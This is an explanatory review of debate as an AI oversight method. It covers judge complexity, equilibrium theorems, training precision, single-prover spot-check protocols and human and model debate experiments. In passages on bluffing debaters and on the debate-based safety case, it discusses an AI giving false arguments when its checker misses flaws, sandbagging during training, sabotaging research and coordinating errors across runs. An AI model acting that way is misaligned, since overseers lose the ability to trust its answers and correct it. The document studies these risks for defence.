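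A single question can still leave plenty of room for rhetoric. A question of 10,000 symbols, as in the earlier example, is roughly 1,700 words, close to the 1,900 or so that the AI wrote in a typical conversation in the study. A rater who relies on A's summary of a trial in an earlier entry is reading A's choice of words and emphasis. The plan could instead require A to quote the trial report and list every relevant passage. B could then challenge the list if A left out the passage about dropouts.

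Developers could also divide large judgements into smaller ones. For example, they could replace the question of whether a trial is flawed with questions about how many students dropped out, whether the analysis includes them, and whether that could change the result. Each question would give A less room to persuade, but A would have to predict more human answers correctly. Even very short questions aren't always safe, because a persuasive fallacy may take only one sentence. The limited AI in Hackenburg's study was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by nearly ten points.

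### How many bits a judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term *debate query complexity* for the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question or the debaters' messages, to be sure of the right verdict.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. A judge who reads q bits, using each to decide which to read next, can reach at most about 2^q positions across all possible debates, and these must include every bit of the question. For a million-bit question, the minimum is about 20 bits.

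For the opposite direction, suppose the judge would normally need a long calculation on the debate to decide who won. The debaters can apply the circuit protocol described earlier to that calculation, so the judge reads only log m + 3 bits, where m is the number of gates in the circuit.

Together, these arguments show that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE/poly by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in n and a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that any problem a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits is in this class. Letting the judge make random choices doesn't improve the result for these problems.

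It would be hard to prove that judges must read much more than the minimum. A proof that the judge must read log n + 6 bits for some problem in P (the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time) would also imply that circuits for that problem need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

The measure counts every bit equally and assumes that the judge reads each one correctly. This is reasonable for a circuit, where the judge can check a gate against a small table. But whether a caffeine trial has a clear flaw is also a single bit, even if a panel of statisticians needs a week to agree on it. If the panel answers one in ten such questions wrongly, one in ten debates decided by such a question will end with the wrong verdict, however little else the judge reads.

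## From a winning strategy that exists to one that training finds

Even a judge who never made a mistake would be of little use if the debaters played badly. The theorems describe debaters who follow particular strategies, and developers have to produce those debaters by training. For the theorems to apply to a trained model, four premises must hold:

1. A network of the size that developers can train is able to play the honest strategy.
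2. Training brings A and B to an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to another strategy.
3. At that equilibrium, A answers nearly all of the training questions correctly.
4. A keeps answering correctly when people use it on new questions.

The existing proofs mostly concern accuracy at equilibrium. They also put an upper bound on how large the debaters need to be, but they don't cover whether training reaches an equilibrium or whether A's behaviour lasts.

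### Being able to play the honest strategy

In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol specifies the honest strategy. A language model that can follow written instructions can play this strategy for a short program. For a long program, the model must keep track of its place over a million steps and predict human answers with the tiny error rates calculated earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models to know a good deal about human judgement before debate training begins and to learn more during it.

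Prover-estimator debate may require much more computation from B. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable B exists with a size of at most about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits, q is the number of subclaims, d is the number of levels and η is B's margin of error. Size is the number of steps in B's calculation, and B may consult A at each step. With three subclaims, five levels and a margin of 0.0044, the formula gives about two billion steps for every bit of the question. This is an upper bound, but the proof does not guarantee that a copy of A with the same computing budget would be a suitable B.

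### Why existence is not learnability

Proving that a good B exists doesn't show that training can find it. For example, a program of a few lines that prints the two prime factors of RSA-2048 exists, since it only has to contain the two numbers, but nobody knows how to write it.

The B in the prover-estimator proof is similar. The proof constructs it through the repeated corrections described earlier, which are a form of gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run", because each step needs the true answers and finding those takes exponential computation.

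The difficulty is in finding the list of adjustments that the finished B contains. The procedure has already fixed their directions, so B can apply them to a new question without knowing the true answer.

In real training, B gets a human verdict only on the last claim of each debate. For every claim above that, its reward depends on whether its estimate agrees with the estimates it gives one level down. What B learns from the human verdicts may therefore take a long time to affect its estimates for the top-level claims. Training might still find a good B by some other route, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

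Doubly-efficient debate gives developers an easier starting point because they know what the honest strategy is. They could train A and B on correct transcripts of short programs before self-play begins. Self-play could still lead the models away from the honest strategy if a dishonest one wins more often against an imperfect opponent.

### How close to equilibrium training must get

The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate limits how far the debaters' strategies can be from an exact equilibrium. Let α be the most that either debater could gain on average by switching strategies, on a scale where B loses one point for a complete error in the last round. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1) and the theorem's other conditions hold, A answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This is true of every such equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which one training finds.

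With ε = 0.05 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that more than 75% of A's answers are correct only if α is below about 0.004 when ρ is 1.5, or below about 0.00001 when ρ is 4. The same limit applies to the share of questions for which A has no provable argument, and to the share for which it has no stable one. Each share can be at most one question in 228 when ρ is 1.5, or one in 82,000 when ρ is 4.

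The limit is so strict because A earns only the opening reward for a correct answer. When ρ is 4, this reward is about 0.0002, while the last round alone is worth up to one point, so a small imperfection in the debaters' play in later rounds can outweigh it.

The proof also shows how much the guarantee weakens if training falls short. If the gap is 0.01 and ρ is 1.5, the guarantee drops from 75% to about 62%. If the gap is the same but ρ is 4, there is no guarantee, although A's answers might still be good.

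The noise in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, is much larger than these limits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to debate solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and A's reward was its share of the votes. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, the typical error in this share is about 0.18. Even after pooling several training runs, Kenton and colleagues could estimate A's highest accuracy only to within about 0.01.

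If payoffs in prover-estimator debate were as noisy as those votes, measuring A's average payoff to the required precision would take about 1,600 debates at a ρ of 1.5 and about 210 million at a ρ of 4. Training averages over many debates, so it can respond to differences that are too small to detect in a single debate. But these figures are for only one pair of strategies, and α depends on the best alternative among all the strategies a debater could play.

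Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more favourable estimate, in which training gets a useful signal after about ρ^d debates. For five levels and a ρ of 4, that is about 1,000. If the signal has to be distinguishable from noise of the size above, training needs more than 30,000 debates.

The deterministic protocol of 2023 needs much less precise training than prover-estimator debate. Suppose A chooses which answer to defend and scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An honest A would win every debate, so at a gap of α it must already be winning at least 1 − α of them. An honest B would win whenever A's answer is false, so A's win rate can exceed its share of correct answers by at most α. A's share of correct answers is therefore at least 1 − 2α, and a gap of 0.125 is enough to guarantee 75%. However, this assumes that both debaters could play the honest strategy without error over the whole transcript,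 a requirement that prover-estimator debate relaxes.

### A debater B that misses half of all flaws

A weak B is most harmful on questions that A can't solve. Suppose A again earns 1 for winning a debate and 0 for losing or for admitting that it doesn't know the answer. The judge checks whichever step B names, so a sound argument always wins.

| What A does | A's average reward if B finds every flaw | A's average reward if B misses half of all flaws |
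|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct answer with a sound argument | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a false answer with a flawed argument | 0 | 0.5 |
| Admits that it doesn't know | 0 | 0 |

A still does better by being honest when it can solve the question. When it can't, a false answer earns 0.5 and an honest admission earns nothing. If A can solve 60% of the questions, bluffing on the rest raises its average reward from 0.6 to 0.8, so training would encourage A to bluff. In use, people trust A's answer unless B objects, so half of the false answers get through and make up a quarter of the answers people accept.

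Developers could give A a small reward for admitting ignorance, but this works only if the reward is larger than the share of flaws that B misses. That share could grow during training. For example, if B tends to overlook missing data, training will push A towards false arguments that depend on missing data, and B will miss a larger share of the flaws. Once B misses nearly all of them, a false answer earns about as much reward as a correct one, so A has little reason to solve even the questions it could solve.

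If B could learn to find these flaws, it would gain by doing so, and the situation wouldn't be an equilibrium. But gradient descent changes a network in small steps and may stop at a *local equilibrium*, where no small change helps. In the caffeine example, B might have to notice that students are missing, estimate how much this matters and explain it to a rater. If B gets no reward until it can do all three, it may never learn any of them.

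### Updating B several times for each update of A

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update B several times for every update of A. Their soundness theorem constructs B for one particular A, so B needs time to learn while A stays the same. Each update of A should then come from debates in which B plays close to its best response. If B can learn to find the flaws in A's current arguments before A's next update, A isn't rewarded for those arguments.

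Researchers have trained language models as leader and follower in other games. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the follower's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 2.5 times the leader's. The training method in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) alternates between the two sides and only approximates the equilibrium. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader was still improving near the end of training. These examples show that developers can run this kind of training, but not that it comes within 0.004 of an equilibrium.

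Instead of using leader-follower training, Kenton and colleagues trained a single network to play both roles, with roughly half of each batch for A and half for B. Sharing a network helps give B the information A has, which Irving considers necessary. But every update for A also changes B, so developers can't keep A fixed while B catches up. Separate networks would solve this but need twice the memory. Even with batches split about equally, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. In preliminary runs, keeping B fixed worked no better than having no B, which fits the advice that B has to keep up with A.

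Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters' play had stabilized. They had A debate versions of B from slightly earlier and later in training, because a steady win rate between the current A and the current B could mean that both were improving at the same pace. A's results against a fixed B stopped improving consistently after about 40% of the training run, and B's results against a fixed A stopped improving after about 25%. They saw no clear sign that A and B were cycling through the same strategies.

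This is reasonable evidence of a local equilibrium. But every opponent came from a nearby point in the same kind of training, so a very different strategy might still beat the trained debaters.

A harder test would be to freeze A and continue training B. If A's reward falls, B had room to improve, and the gap is at least as large as the fall. If the reward doesn't fall, there may be no better strategy, or training may have failed to find one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests this test as one of several ways to check whether training has left high-reward strategies unexplored.

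### Learning in very large games

Many general methods for finding an equilibrium have to consider every possible move, which is infeasible when a move can be any piece of text. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible messages of 1,000 bits. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how players can learn in games this large.

They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned over T games by playing the single best move in every game. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both players' regret per game approaches zero, the mixture of moves they have played approaches an equilibrium.

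Suppose each player has an oracle that instantly finds the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that even then, without further structure in the game, an efficient player can't avoid regret of order √N, where N is the number of possible moves. For messages of 1,000 bits, √N is more than 10^150. Always playing the oracle's best response also makes a player predictable. If B always inspects the part of the argument where A has lied most often, A can put its next lie somewhere else.

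Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses a response solves this problem, because regret is then only of order √(T ln N). For N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693. Leaving out constant factors, average regret would fall to 0.0044, the precision from the equilibrium theorem for ρ = 1.5, after about 36 million games. It would fall to 0.000012, the precision for ρ = 4, after nearly five trillion.

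The theorem's game is even larger, because each move in it is a whole strategy, such as a trained network. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln N is about 11 billion, and the same formula gives nearly 600 trillion games at a ρ of 1.5. All of these figures are worst-case bounds that ignore any structure in the game, and real training relies heavily on structure.

The assumption of an oracle is a more serious problem, because the oracle finds the best of 10^301 messages in a single step, and finding good responses is the job of training. The guarantee also applies to the mixture of everything a player has played over T games, but developers normally release only the last version of a model.

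Chen and colleagues tested the idea of noise in a small experiment. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds, and a third copy judged them without seeing the passage. Adding noise to the debaters' rewards and choosing their words at random increased the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because the researchers compared three variants with the control and used a one-sided test. They also didn't update the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would reach an equilibrium.

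### What the safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, describes a hypothetical case where these questions matter in practice. An AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre, on tasks that would each take a person one to two weeks. The company has to argue that the agent won't sabotage the research, and the first part of its argument is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. This part requires three claims.

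The first is that a suitable pair of debaters exists, and that B needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than A. The company would support this with a proof like the one for prover-estimator debate.

It must also show that training has reached a local equilibrium. The evidence would be diminishing gains from further training and outputs that look reasonable. Tests like the one by Kenton and colleagues could strengthen this evidence.

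The hardest claim to support is that the local equilibrium is also close to a global one. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium in a leader-follower game when a table lists all the strategies and payoffs. They call this evidence weak, since debate isn't such a game. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the table, and even a table listing every possible 1,000-bit message would have about 10^301 rows. They also warn that turning a model's intuitions into arguments might require very large trees of claims, which would slow training.

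Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor local equilibrium. A model might also deliberately underperform during training, and they call the lack of any guarantee against this a "major gap". Their view that deliberate underperformance is the main way for training to fail is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave a blank for evidence of the stability condition, which says that small errors in a debate won't change its conclusion.

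Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It is useful mainly as a list of what researchers would have to show. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, instead of justifying the system after they have built it.

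### From training questions to new ones

Suppose training succeeds and A answers 99% of the training questions correctly. This is an average, so the errors might all be on one topic. If 1% of the questions are about database migrations and A gets all of those wrong, a user who asks only about migrations will get only wrong answers. The equilibrium theorem can't rule this out because it covers only the mix of questions used in training.

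Buhl and colleagues would deal with such changes by continuing to train the agent while it works. The company would use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and would regularly update the agent with the same kind of reward as before, so that training would adapt if the agent started to meet new questions.

Some errors would still happen before the next update, so the method is suitable only where a small number of errors cannot do serious damage. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between updates and 1% are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, and the company would need to show that sabotage takes considerably more. With the 75% guarantee worked out above, it would have to allow for up to 250 bad actions.

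The agent also mustn't be able to concentrate its errors in a few runs. An average error rate of 1% over 100 separate runs of 1,000 actions could mean 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre after each run to make coordination between runs harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

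The research paper that leaves the data centre would face a stricter check. B, a version of the model trained as a checker, would debate the paper several times. The company would use the paper only if it passed every debate. If B misses a flaw half the time and the debates are independent, a flawed paper has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten debates. If B can't recognise that kind of flaw, the paper will pass all ten.

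## Proofs with a single AI instead of two debaters

Every protocol described so far needs a second AI that can find the flaws in a false argument and has a reason to point them out. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate works only if the two AIs have equal abilities, training gives them the right incentives and one of them tells the truth. They worry most about truthfulness, because it depends on the 2018 bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They propose having a person question a single AI, the *prover*, instead.

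### What the 2023 theorem needs from its debaters

The 2023 theorem doesn't require the two debaters to have equal abilities. An honest debater that can run the whole program and predict human answers correctly can beat even an opponent with unlimited computing power. Equal abilities matter in protocols where debater A can rely on intuition without writing out its reasons.

The objection about truthfulness is stronger. Suppose A supports a false claim with a transcript that contains one false step, and B challenges a correct step, either by mistake or because the two are cooperating. The judge finds nothing wrong with that step and accepts the false claim. The theorem guarantees only that the debater on the correct side wins if it plays honestly. Nobody knows in advance which side that is, so both AIs must be able and willing to play the honest strategy.

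In a sound proof with one AI, a false claim will probably fail whatever the prover does, so people can reject lies without trusting any AI. Accepting a true claim still requires a prover that can and will defend it. The prover also has less incentive to bluff than A had in the earlier example, where B missed half of all flaws and a false answer earned A half as much as a correct one. If false claims pass at most 5% of the time, a false answer earns at most a twentieth as much as a correct one, however good the prover becomes at lying.

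### Why human judgement breaks ordinary proofs

Verifying a purely mechanical computation doesn't require a second AI. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that the 2018 form of debate can settle.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, so at x = 3 and y = 5, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. A long logical claim becomes a polynomial, and the prover must make claims about its values. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree 100, agree at no more than 100 points. If the judge picks a point at random from a million possibilities, a false polynomial passes with probability at most one in 10,000.

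This method fails when the computation includes questions to a human rater. A computer stores each question as a string of zeros and ones, but the judge would need the rater's answer for strings that contain other numbers, such as 3 or 5, and these don't correspond to any question. Extending the rater's answers to a polynomial would give a value for such strings, but calculating it generally requires the rater's answers to every possible question, and there are 2^300 possible questions of 300 bits.

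Debate avoids the problem. In its simplest form, one debater chooses some of the truth values in a logical formula, the other chooses the rest, and the judge then evaluates the formula. Every value is zero or one, so the judge can ask a person any question in the formula.

A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when all the participants can consult the same black box, whatever that box contains. The PSPACE result for debate relativises, but Shamir's doesn't. As Chen and colleagues report, AISI's alignment team argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can write out a person's judgement as a formula.

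This is a rule of thumb, and relativising isn't enough by itself. An oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not of the AI's. The rule also doesn't apply when the judge is software. Amit, Goldwasser and others have trained models to prove their answers to an automatic verifier, but Chen and colleagues note that this work concerns computations for which single-prover proofs already exist.

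### When every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no succinct argument in the random oracle model (ROM) can cover computations that consult the model's black box. A *succinct argument* is a proof that takes far less work to check than the computation it concerns, and that no prover with limited computing power can fake. The ROM gives everyone a black box whose answers resemble independent coin tosses, so the result rules out a cleverer proof that could deal with any black box.

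Suppose a program sends the box a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, and the other 999,999 answers don't reveal that one is false. A verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random misses a single false one 99.9% of the time. In a debate, B would name the false answer and the judge would check only that one.

Human answers, unlike coin tosses, have regularities that a proof might be able to exploit. The result rules out a single-prover method that works for every oracle and every computation, so Chen and colleagues restrict either the computation or the oracle.

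### Spot checks on a fixed record

They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. They consider this a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. Irving has described the safety of debate in similar terms, asking first whether every slightly perturbed version of the full computation would be safe, and then whether debate training produces one of those versions.

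Changing one answer can alter the program's later questions, but the definition counts only the deliberate changes as errors. If a false answer makes the program drop a study, the questions skipped as a result don't count. A program therefore isn't robust if one false early answer can make the whole analysis wrong.

The most efficient protocol for robust computations uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the program and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
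2. The prover sends the verifier a hash of the record, a short string that commits it to every entry.
3. The prover shows that it knows a record matching the hash, and that the program ends in yes if the oracle gives the recorded answers.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
5. The verifier checks these entries against the hash and puts each question to a person. One wrong answer is enough to reject the claim.

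The third step involves no human judgement, because the record supplies all the answers. Chen and colleagues use a protocol, published by Joe Kilian in 1992, that rewrites a proof so that a single mechanical mistake shows up almost everywhere and a few random checks will find it. A false human answer doesn't spread because no calculation ties it to the other answers. Spot checks find false answers reliably only when there are many, but robustness means that a liar needs many to succeed.

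If 1% of the answers are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier finds a false answer about 95% of the time, regardless of the record's length. In the caffeine meta-analysis, with its 50,000 opinions, 300 checks would take 25 hours, compared with five minutes for a debate. The published protocol makes 2/ε checks, which is 200 in this case, and guarantees only that a false claim fails at least half the time. Extra checks or repeated runs would strengthen that guarantee.

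A liar who falsified fewer than 500 of the 50,000 opinions might escape detection, but this wouldn't change the conclusion of a 1%-robust analysis. The same margin covers mistakes by the people who answer, so the conclusion would stay the same even if a liar exploited all 50 or so systematic errors in the earlier example.

An honest prover can be slightly wrong too and still pass, although the published test rejects any mismatch it finds. A prover that mispredicts one opinion in 1,000 passes all 300 checks about 74% of the time. In deterministic debate, it would need to produce 50,000 correct opinions and would have almost no chance of doing so. A more lenient verifier could check 1,000 entries and allow up to four mismatches. The honest prover would then pass more than 99% of the time, and a dishonest prover with 1% of its answers false would pass about 3% of the time. The published proof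 doesn't cover this variant.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on cryptography and are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. Here the verifier must separately check that the revealed questions are the ones the program would have asked. Otherwise the prover could replace a question about a flawed trial with one about a sound trial and answer it truthfully. This check is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. In that case, the prover sends checksums of its answers at the start, and the protocol works backwards through the levels of questions with a separate proof for each. The number of human answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

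All of these protocols assume that the verifier has the program, so somebody must already know how the task should be done. In the 2023 paper's extension to witnesses, A can supply the plan. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to do. They also haven't tested which realistic tasks are robust or whether the protocols would run efficiently in practice.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

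Chen and colleagues' other protocol makes no assumption about the computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that anyone can evaluate at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all of the program's questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. It proves that the program outputs yes given these answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). For a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2^128 possible points, false answers pass this single check with probability less than 1 in 10^30. The protocol could suit a fixed copy of a database, because a computer can extend its entries to such a polynomial, but it doesn't suit human raters, who can't answer questions at the extra points.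 They describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Three conditions applied to 300 studies

Robustness resembles two conditions from the debate protocols, the Lipschitz condition (best met when K is small) and stability (which calls for a small ρ). All three limit how much errors in individual judgements can affect the conclusion, but they permit different errors.

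Suppose 200 of the 300 studies in a review support a claim, and a simple majority would establish it. Raters agree about every study. The claim loses its majority if 50 of the favourable verdicts are wrong.

| Condition | Errors it permits | Result for this review |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | A small error in the stated probability of every answer, with each answer then drawn independently | K is about 3.2 |
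| Stability | A small error in the estimate for every study, even if the errors are linked | ρ is 4 |
| Robustness | Completely false answers about a limited share of the studies, which a liar may choose | 49 of 300 studies, or 16% |

As with the earlier panel of 99 papers, rare independent errors would almost never overturn this majority, but linked errors could. Robustness doesn't involve probabilities, and 49 false verdicts are harmless however the liar chooses them.

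If a prover's record shows 200 favourable studies when there is no real majority, at least 50 of its 300 entries are false. Seventeen random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the formal definition requires that, for every possible input, the output stays the same despite some errors. A plain majority rule doesn't meet this requirement because some reviews will split 151 to 149, so a researcher would have to exclude close results from the guarantee.

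The margin also depends on how many opinions go into each verdict. Suppose the plan reaches its 300 verdicts through 50,000 opinions, and one false opinion is enough to reverse a verdict. A liar then needs 50 false opinions, or 0.1% of the record, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks instead of 17. At five minutes each, those checks would take about 250 hours.

### Decisive questions

Robustness is the most demanding of the three conditions. Suppose the claim in the review also requires a fair search for studies, and one question in the plan settles whether the search was fair. K remains about 3.2 and ρ rises only to 5, because an error of one percentage point in the answer to that question changes the conclusion by about one point. But a false answer to it can now overturn the result. If the plan has 50,000 opinions, 300 spot checks would miss that answer more than 99% of the time.

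Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust by adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This can work for one decisive question. If the plan includes about 1,020 versions of it, a lying prover has to falsify more than 500 of the answers, which is 1% of the record. The prover predicts all the answers, and people answer only the versions that the spot checks select.

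Redundancy doesn't help with a long chain of steps. Suppose 1,000 steps must all hold and the plan repeats each question equally often. A dishonest AI has to falsify only half the versions of one step, or one answer in 2,000. Finding one of them with 95% probability takes about 6,000 random checks, whereas a person could check each of the 1,000 steps once.

Such a chain fails all three conditions, since K and ρ are both 1,000 and a single false answer would overturn the conclusion. A mathematical proof has this form, as do the claims that no function in a program opens a security hole and that no clause in a contract creates a loophole. A review that splits 151 to 149 also fails, since K and ρ are both 151. The deterministic debate of 2023 can handle all of these cases with one question to a person, if A can write out the whole argument and B is able and willing to find the false step.

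## Experiments with human and language-model debaters

Almost all experiments on debate use a looser format than the protocols described so far. Two debaters exchange short speeches, a judge reads them and picks an answer, and the experimenters, who know the right answer, count how often the judge picks it. Nobody writes out a full transcript, and debater B doesn't have to name a false step.

### Consultancy and the judge who works alone

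Many experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which they assign a single AI an answer to argue for, and that answer is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for today's training on human ratings, where no opponent argues against the model.

Suppose a judge answers 70% of the questions correctly alone, 60% after consultancy and 68% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge does better alone. Beating consultancy shows that an opponent limits the harm a misleading adviser can do. Accuracy after a debate has to exceed the judge's accuracy alone to show that debaters add something useful.

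A later remake of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits shows how large the difference can be. The judge was a small network that saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares, and a near-exhaustive search chose the squares. As the consultant's search grew stronger, the judge's accuracy fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% on six sets of images. Accuracy with debate held steady and finished 4.8% to 22.9% above accuracy with consultancy. But debate never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant with no skill at choosing squares. That consultant's results amounted to averaging the judge's opinion over many random selections. When the experimenters retrained the judge on the kind of evidence it would face, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

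### Debates about stories the judge hadn't read

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, usually a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions in one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

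Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when they hired half of New York University's debate team and let the debaters show the judge verified quotations from the story. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, reports that judges did significantly better after debates than after consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't have this effect.

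Khan and colleagues (2024) got language models to debate well through careful prompting and again found that debate beat consultancy. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants got better at persuading them. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the comparison with consultancy is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right on 90% of the questions where the consultant defends the right answer and on 10% of the others, or 50% overall, which almost any debate would beat.

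Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. They also trained the judge so that its confidence would match its accuracy. Debate was the only protocol they tried in which more skilful debaters led to significantly more accurate judges.

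Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so part of the earlier gain came from debaters finding the right passage for a judge who could understand it unaided. A 2024 Google DeepMind study led by Kenton tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge, a weaker language model, could see in full. Debate had only a small advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

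### People judging debates between AI systems

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five conditions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants picked a statement before and after reading the debate.

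Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028), but didn't change significantly among people who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group's second answers were clearly better than its first, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 53 ended up right. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group's percentages fit 80 people, of whom 39 ended up right. Luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the final scores about a quarter of the time in groups of these sizes.

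Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues took votes in groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Filtering verdicts by the judges' confidence also raised accuracy. Judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised this to 74.0%. A cutoff of 85 gave 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts, so developers who trained only on those would have to pay for several times as many verdicts to get the same amount of data.

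Language models were less consistent as judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so false arguments had more chances to mislead them than true arguments had to correct them.

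### When the judge can see the whole solution

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge is a weaker model than the debaters but has all the information. Debater A solves a problem and argues for its solution, and Debater B says whether it agrees and why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

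The baseline was *open consultancy*, in which A argues for its own solution instead of an assigned one. This is a stricter test because A's arguments usually match its own assessment of the solution. A judge that accepted every solution from the strongest programming model would be right 74% of the time, so accuracy would overrate a careless judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The judge that accepted everything would score only about 0.42.

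| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +0.140 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +0.014, not significant |
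| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.002, not significant |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 0.073.

These results depended on how well B could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the three pairs that gained, B did this better than a judge who saw only A's solution, and the judge's score after the debate came within 0.03 of B's own. In the other two pairs, B was no better at it than the judge. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since on the programming tasks it was widest for the last pair, which gained nothing.

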